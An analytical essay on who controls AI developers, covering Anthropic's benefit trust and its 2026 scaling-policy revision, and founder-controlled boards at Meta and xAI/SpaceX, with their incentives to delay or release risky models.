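Research on group polarization partly supports this reply, since trustees drawn from one movement would be more likely to talk each other into an extreme position. Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs probably learned about risk in very different ways. A director like Narasimhan could be useful for similar reasons, since drug companies routinely delay products, or abandon them after years of work, when a trial goes badly.

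But broad expertise doesn't motivate people to investigate, as Che and Kartik found that disagreement does. A trustee who has no firm opinion about AI risk may be content with the company's briefings. Expertise of any kind is also a poor guide to how much profit a person would give up. At a drug company, a regulator usually decides whether the evidence is good enough, so Narasimhan's career doesn't show what he would do if the decision were his and a rival were about to launch.

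Mowshowitz's reading is therefore a fair description of the trustees' careers, but a weaker guide to how they would vote. Bernanke might be stricter than a safety researcher who believes that Anthropic has to stay ahead of less careful companies. Outsiders can't tell from the public record, which is a problem for a body meant to make a promise believable. If researchers or legislators can't predict that the trustees would insist on a delay, they have little reason to count on one.

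### A trustee who went to work for the company

Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, later left the trust and became an Anthropic executive. He thus joined the management supervised by directors he had helped choose.

This doesn't violate independence as lawyers usually define it. Trustees can't own a stake in Anthropic, and that rule applied to him while he was a trustee. Stock exchanges look mostly at where a director used to work, because people may still feel loyal to an old employer. Here the risk comes from a possible future job. A trustee who hopes to join Anthropic has a reason to be agreeable, and a senior job there can come with shares. Banning trustees from owning shares removes much less of the temptation if they can earn shares by changing jobs.

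There is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient with the company while he was a trustee. He may have concluded that he could do more for the mission from inside, and an executive who understands the trust could help it get information. But current and prospective trustees now know that a trustee can become an executive at the company. When a trustee supports management, outsiders will find it harder to rule out ambition as the reason.

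The trustees' pay creates a milder version of the same problem. They reportedly earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and although this pay isn't tied to the share price, they must be re-elected every year to keep it. Making former trustees wait two or three years before working for Anthropic would address the more serious risk. It would also put off some good candidates, and the trust has already had trouble keeping its seats full.

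### How the trust has used its power

Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, or sooner if the company reached funding milestones. It met that deadline when Narasimhan joined on April 14, 2026. If Liddell is one of the trust's directors, as loops infers from the other seats, that appointment brought the trust's directors to four of seven for the first time.

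This majority lasted just over five weeks. Kreps resigned on May 22, probably because of a conflict of interest, and the trust hadn't replaced him by late October. During those five months, three of the six directors were ones the trust had elected, and the chief executive could break a tie. The prospectus that gave the founders 50.1% of the general vote appeared while the seat was still empty.

The trustees may have been slow because they were being careful. Few people know enough to supervise Anthropic, have no conflicting interests and want the job, and the trustees might reasonably have preferred an empty seat to a bad director they would then have to remove. They also had to replace several trustees who had left. But the trust could do little for the mission while it wasn't electing directors. The delay didn't harm the company's executives, so they had no strong reason to hurry the trustees.

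In the best-known example of the trust's influence, trustees reportedly advised Anthropic on the limited release of Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company at first let only selected organizations use it. This suggests that Anthropic's executives consult the trustees before important releases, whereas OpenAI's directors weren't consulted about ChatGPT. But the advice is weak evidence of the trust's power. Anthropic already had good reasons to be careful with a model that could help criminals break into computers, and the limited release won it praise from some security experts. The advice would show that the trust can restrain the company only if the trustees had wanted something that the executives didn't.

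### What the 2026 policy revision removed

A harder case came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Since 2023, the policy had committed the company to pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't put in place the safeguards their capabilities called for. The only exceptions concerned other developers' conduct. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor. From October 2024, the policy said the company might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent measures.

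The revision replaced that promise to pause with a promise to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic kept the measures it thought it could carry out alone and turned the stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving its safeguards, both of which give outsiders more to examine than before.

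Anthropic's main reason was that a careful company that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace, and the world might be no safer. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else that the danger was real. Governments had done less than it had hoped in 2023. Some of the safeguards the policy would have required for later models, such as security against the best-equipped states, were probably beyond any single company.

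These are serious reasons, and someone who cared only about safety could accept them. An economist would also expect a company in the position Rogoff described to give reasons much like these. The promise had helped Anthropic hire researchers and win trust when making it meant giving up little. By 2026 the company had much more to lose by pausing, and it changed the promise before it had to keep it. Anthropic could have made the argument about rivals from the beginning, since it had competitors in 2023 too. By its own account, its view of how likely others were to adopt similar rules had changed.

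Under the policy, such a change needed the board's approval, and the board had to consult the trust first but didn't need its consent. The board approved the change, and no trustee or director is known to have objected in public. The trust had not yet filled its fourth seat on the board. The trustees may have argued against the change, improved it or supported it wholeheartedly, but outsiders can't tell which.

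Under the old wording, a director who wanted to hold back an unsafe model in January 2026 could point to the company's written promise and ask her colleagues to keep it. By March, she would first have had to persuade them that Anthropic had a significant lead, or that a pause was wise on its merits. Who the directors are matters more when the rule is weaker, but the trust was meanwhile moving away from choosing people for their views on AI risk.

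Eight months later, Anthropic told investors much the same thing about its rivals. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company won't slow down on its own and expects to fall behind if it can't use AI to speed up its own research. He also thinks the company plays down how much it would give up for safety. A prospectus is a legal document that warns buyers how they could lose money, so it may not be the best evidence of a company's values. But buyers would have wanted to know if Anthropic meant to give up large profits for safety.

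### Is the trust powerless?

Critics had suspected for years that the trust couldn't restrain the company. Their first argument was that a supermajority of stockholders could change it. Anthropic hadn't published the size of that supermajority, so for all anyone knew, a handful of large investors could abolish the trust whenever it became inconvenient. Amazon and Google had put billions of dollars into the company. A trustee who knew that the stockholders could overrule her might not try to stop a release, and then they would never need to use their power.

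The listing partly settles this, because Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N shares, which carry almost no votes, and an activist who bought every Class A share on the market would still have less than half the general vote. Class T has no expiry date. If someone with no commitment to the mission somehow got hold of it, Anthropic's rules would still require the directors to follow the company's public benefit purpose.

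But this defends the trust against investors, and the executives are the people most likely to want a particular model released. The founders can't use their 50.1% to dismiss the trust's directors, but they can influence who becomes a trustee, contest the designated seat and appeal to the staff, and they control most of what the trustees hear. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. That seems right for the seat on which a majority depends, though the trust could still elect its other three directors as it liked.

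Defenders also point out that a rarely used power can have an effect. Directors who want re-election have a reason to satisfy the trustees, and executives may drop a reckless plan because they expect the board to reject it. The trustees reportedly attend meetings and receive regular reports, so they are probably better informed than the directors who dismissed Altman. Morley and colleagues called the trust a "modest experiment" and never presented it as a guarantee. On this view, a trust that publicly fought the company every year would suggest it had chosen the wrong directors.

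This argument is plausible, but a trust with no influence could have left the same quiet record. The two explanations predict different outcomes only when the founders want something that the trustees think is dangerous. The trustees would then need all four seats filled, directors who agreed with them, and enough time to replace any who didn't. If they had to replace the designated director, they might also have to win a vote of several thousand employees while a rival was preparing its own release. It would be quicker to refuse approval under the clause on marginal risk, one of the few Anthropic rules that let the trust stop something directly, but that works only if the executives base their case on marginal risk.

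The trustees' other quick option is to resign and say why. If five well-known people left together over a dangerous model, they would alarm Anthropic's staff and customers, and Bernanke, as a former chair of the Federal Reserve, could easily get a hearing from investors or Congress. This may be the best argument for choosing trustees with reputations earned elsewhere over less famous people who know more about AI.

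Some critics have proposed easier improvements. At least one trustee could work full time, with her own staff, and spend much of that time talking to Anthropic's researchers and outside experts. The trustees could also choose directors before discussing any candidates with the executives. That would slow the search and make an occasional bad choice more likely, since the executives know what the board lacks, but it would stop the executives from steering the trust away from someone they expected to be difficult.

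## Meta and xAI: boards chosen by a controlling founder

Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general vote, but they can't fill the four board seats that belong to the trust. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, has enough votes to elect Meta's whole board. Elon Musk has the same power at SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns his AI developer, xAI. Directors at either company can hold any opinion about AI, but they keep their seats only while the founder accepts how they act on it.

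### How a minority of the shares can elect every director

Zuckerberg owns about 13.4% of Meta but controls about 60.6% of the votes, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). Most of his shares are Class B, which carry ten votes each, while the public buys Class A shares, which carry one. If Meta had only 1,000 shares, his 134 would carry 1,340 votes and everyone else's 866 would carry 866, giving him just under 61% of the total. By the same arithmetic, he would keep his majority until his stake fell to one-eleventh, or about 9%.

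He could have reached that point if Meta had kept selling Class A shares to pay for AI, though only after it had raised about $700 billion. In October 2026 Meta announced new Class C shares, which carry no votes and should start trading in January 2027. Meta can then sell as many Class C shares as investors will buy without weakening his control.

According to Meta's *Information Statement Pursuant to Section 14(c)* (2026), seven holding companies with 56.1% of the votes approved the change by written consent on October 20, without a shareholder meeting. Delaware law lets a majority remove directors without giving a reason, so Zuckerberg could presumably replace a director just as quickly. He would face almost no legal obstacle, but he would still have to put up with bad publicity, worried employees and some difficulty finding a good replacement.

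Musk has even more control at SpaceX. He held 85.1% of the votes when the company filed to go public in May 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Investors who objected to the arrangement put the figure at 79%, with 42% of the equity. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended prospectus, says that he elects a majority of the board through Class B shares alone, and the remaining directors as long as he has most of the combined vote. He owned 93.6% of the Class B shares. If his shares lose their extra votes when he sells them, as Zuckerberg's do, he could sell more than nine-tenths of them and still choose most of the board.

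Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, though he could then replace them. Fortune (2026) reported that only a vote of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, so he would have to vote for his own removal.

### Who sits on Meta's board

Meta has twelve directors, and all except Zuckerberg count as independent under the stock exchange's rules. All eleven joined after he became chief executive, five of them since 2024.

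| Director | Joined | Background | Role on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Arnold | 2024 | Energy trader and philanthropist | Risk and strategy committee; audit and privacy committee |
| John Elkann | 2024 | Head of the investment company Exor | Compensation, nominating and governance committee |
| Charles Songhurst | 2024 | Technology investor, formerly at Microsoft | Chairs the risk and strategy committee |
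| Dana White | 2024 | Head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship | Risk and strategy committee |
| Patrick Collison | 2025 | Co-founder of the payments company Stripe | No committee |

Meta's *Proxy Statement Pursuant to Section 14(a)* (2026) justifies these choices by the directors' business experience, praising Collison, for example, for understanding the "dynamics of a founder-led company." None of the twelve biographies mentions work on AI safety, and none gives a director's opinion of AI risk as a reason for the appointment. But Songhurst and Collison had both served on a Meta advisory group before they joined the board, so the company had a chance to learn how they thought. Dina Powell McCormick joined the board in 2025, left it the same year and became Meta's president, much as Cuéllar moved from Anthropic's trust into its management.

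Only a committee of independent directors can recommend candidates for Meta's board. This could stop Zuckerberg from putting an obvious crony on the ballot, but the committee's members need his votes every year to stay on the board.

### Marc Andreessen and the case against slowing down

The clearest example of a pro-acceleration director is Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In October 2023, before Meta put him on its risk and strategy committee, he published an essay called the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto." According to Fortune (2023), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and described deaths that AI could have prevented as "a form of murder." He also listed "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names used by what he considers a campaign against technology.

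In 2025 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, helped fund the launch of Leading the Future, a political group that spends against candidates who want strict state laws on AI. This funding is better evidence of his views than an essay, though the firm also invests in AI companies that such laws would affect.

Andreessen joined the board in 2008, fifteen years before he wrote the manifesto, so he can't have been chosen because of it. But Zuckerberg has kept re-electing him since he wrote it, and other shareholders don't seem to mind. The newsletter corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, recalculated the May 2026 votes without Zuckerberg's shares and found 87% support for Andreessen, but only 56.3% for Peggy Alford, who chairs the nominating committee. Investors were probably more annoyed about how Zuckerberg controls Meta than about anything Andreessen had written. A proposal concerning the two classes of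 shares failed with 26.5% of all votes, which must have been at least two-thirds of the votes Zuckerberg didn't control.

Andreessen's opinions may influence Zuckerberg, or Zuckerberg may like having a director who already agrees with him. Either way, if Zuckerberg decided to delay a model for a year, Andreessen couldn't stop him.

### When Meta's directors bargained with Zuckerberg

Directors have more influence when a controlling founder needs their approval. Zuckerberg wanted shares he could sell without losing votes, partly because California was considering a wealth tax that could cost him billions of dollars. Three directors negotiated with him: Songhurst, the former diplomat Robert Kimmitt, and Tony Xu, who runs DoorDash. Xu disclosed that he and Zuckerberg were friends but said the friendship wouldn't affect his judgment.

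Zuckerberg first asked for a pay package and a dividend of 20 Class C shares for each share investors already held. The directors called this "excessive" and at one point talked about resigning. They eventually agreed on one new share for each existing one. Zuckerberg can sell a fifth of his new shares right away, but to sell the rest he has to sell or convert an equal number of his voting shares.

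Some shareholders think the directors still gave in. They sued on October 27, 2026, alleging that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee by threatening to leave California and to block any sale of new voting shares (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). They also point out that Xu had given at least $2 million to a political committee fighting the wealth tax. A Delaware court may therefore have to consider whether a shared political cause makes a director less independent, a question Delaware judges have rarely had to decide.

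A similar plan failed a decade earlier, when the company was still called Facebook. Andreessen sat on the committee that negotiated with Zuckerberg in 2016, and court papers later showed that he had been texting Zuckerberg advice during the talks. Facebook abandoned the plan in 2017, shortly before a trial.

Zuckerberg had a personal interest in both deals, so a committee's approval could help protect them in court. He doesn't need such protection to release an AI model. If the directors objected to a release, he could ignore them, and they could only threaten to resign.

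### What Meta promises about dangerous models

In April 2026, Meta published its current safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity, and loss of control over a model. In July, Meta (2026) published an evaluation of how it applied the framework to a model called Muse Spark 1.1. Before Meta added safeguards, the model reached the "high risk" threshold, though not for loss of control. Meta added several layers of protection, judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower," and released the model.

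Someone at Meta has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and Meta's own safety and security teams wrote the evaluation. Under the previous framework, published in 2025, "senior-level decision-makers" reviewed the researchers' conclusions, which sounds more like executives than directors. In that version, Meta promised not to release a high-risk model and to stop developing one whose risk was critical.

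The board's audit and privacy committee oversees whether Meta's products comply with the law, including products that use generative AI. Since California's SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, this committee would be the natural one to check whether Meta has done so. It is also unusually well protected, because a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission sets extra requirements for its members' independence, and only the nominating committee can recommend removing them. The settlement shows that a government can negotiate rules for the board of a company with a controlling founder. The risk and strategy committee mainly reviews business plans and met only twice in the second half of 2025.

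Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed Muse for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). Kanchwala's *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'* reports that Meta used the time for additional safety checks. The delay was a substantial sacrifice for a company that planned to invest at least $135 billion that year. Zuckerberg was arguing at the time that AI companies didn't need a coordinated slowdown. The delay shows that a chief executive with that view may still hold back his own model, but he also had a reason to mention it.

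The delay is weak evidence about Meta's board because Zuckerberg could have ordered it without the directors. They may have asked for it, approved it or heard about it afterward.

### How xAI became part of SpaceX

Musk set up xAI in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC. The company had dropped that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. CNBC reported the change more than a year later.

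Dropping the status probably changed little about what anyone could enforce, but it removed a director's clearest legal justification for giving up profit to protect the public.

xAI merged with the social network X in 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in early 2026. Final responsibility for xAI now lies with SpaceX's nine-member board, which Musk chairs. IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* lists among its members SpaceX's chief financial officer, several venture capitalists, a private equity investor and a Google executive. These directors are also responsible for rockets, satellites and a social network, so they may have little time for the safety tests of a new AI model. Their names alone can't tell outsiders whether they review models before release.

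xAI published its safety framework in August 2025, about three months after its own deadline. The framework set unusually exact limits. Before releasing a model, xAI wanted it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of dangerous requests, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. Exact limits make it easier to catch a company breaking its promise, and also to see when the promise is a weak one, such as a limit that lets a model lie almost half the time.

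Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade. In the month he incorporated xAI, he signed an open letter asking developers to pause work on models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In 2024 he supported a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models, although most AI companies opposed it. Someone choosing directors for their concern about AI might well have considered him, but he was also building a competitor to OpenAI as fast as he could.

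A controlling founder need not favor acceleration. If Musk concluded that xAI's next model was too dangerous to release, he could stop the release even if no director were cautious, and nobody at SpaceX could overrule him. But the company's caution would last only as long as his. In Rogoff's terms, this is like a government running the central bank itself, with no independent banker to keep to the policy if the government changes its mind.

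### The case for a board that favors speed

When a founder controls a company, it is clear who is responsible. If a Meta model causes a disaster, Zuckerberg can't blame a foundation, a trust or a divided board. He can also act quickly, because he has the power to settle questions on which directors disagree. That speed is useful for safety as well as business, since a company may need to withdraw a dangerous model within hours.

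A controlling founder can also disappoint investors without losing his job. Public shareholders could punish an ordinary chief executive for a long delay, but they can't dismiss Zuckerberg. Many investors still think founder control does more harm than good. Railpen's *Pre-declaration* (2026), which explains the British pension manager's votes at Meta's annual meeting, argues that share structures that give founders control weaken accountability and that any early advantages "fade rapidly."

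Directors who have built technology companies bring useful knowledge too. If an executive says that a month's delay will cost a billion dollars, a researcher who has never run a business may have trouble disputing the figure. Collison or Xu might notice that the executive has assumed customers will never come back. Duchin and colleagues found that outside directors improved results at companies whose business they could easily learn about, and people from the same industry already know some of what they need to learn.

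The moral argument is that slow development also has victims. Andreessen's manifesto, quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), calls medicine "in the stone age" compared with what people and AI could achieve together. Suppose a new medical model would save 1,000 lives a month. Delaying it by three months would result in 3,000 more deaths. If the company feared a disaster that would kill a million people, the delay would save lives on balance only if it reduced the chance of that disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points. A board that never made this comparison could easily be too cautious.

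This is a good reason to count both kinds of death, but not to oppose every delay. If three months of testing would cut the risk by a percentage point, it would save 10,000 lives on average, while 3,000 people would die because of the delay. A director who thinks that any deceleration is killing people may not want to do the calculation. One company's delay would also lead to fewer deaths if a rival is about to release a similar medical model, because patients could use that one instead. Companies often point out that pausing alone is less useful because rivals will carry on, but that also makes the pause less harmful to the public.

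### Would such a board keep a safety promise?

Zuckerberg argues that companies already have strong commercial and legal reasons to make AI safe, including their liability if it causes harm. A pro-acceleration board could enforce a safety promise for those reasons alone. How strictly the board would enforce it depends on how much of the harm the company would have to pay for.

Suppose a release would earn $10 billion but has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $200 billion of damage. If courts would make the company pay $40 billion for the accident, the company's expected cost is $4 billion, and directors who care only about the business would approve the release. Directors who counted the damage to everyone would refuse, because the expected damage is $20 billion. The first group would refuse only if the company had to pay more than half of the damage.

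If a smaller accident then persuades everyone that the chance of the large one is 30%, the company's expected cost rises to $12 billion and the business-minded board will stop the release. The directors don't have to care more about the public than before, because only their estimate of the danger has changed. A refusal from such a board would also be an especially strong warning to outsiders.

In early 2026, shortly before SpaceX bought xAI, people used xAI's Grok model to make large numbers of sexualized images of real women, and some of children. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying customers. It did not block edits that put real people in revealing clothes until several governments had opened investigations or restricted Grok. The order of events suggests that outside pressure mattered more than xAI's safety framework, which mainly covered much larger disasters. But Musk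 might have acted anyway once he saw how people were using the feature.

Relying on accidents to change directors' minds works only if the early accidents are small. A company may have no small accident before a catastrophe, and a very large catastrophe could cause more damage than the company could pay for. Liability gives directors no further reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Pro-safety directors are supposed to act before any accident, while the danger is still a matter of opinion.

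If Meta's directors wanted to stop a release after a warning and Zuckerberg thought they were overreacting, he could remove them before they had finished making their case. They could also resign in protest, but directors who believe that delay leads to deaths would have to be very worried about a model to give up their seats over it.
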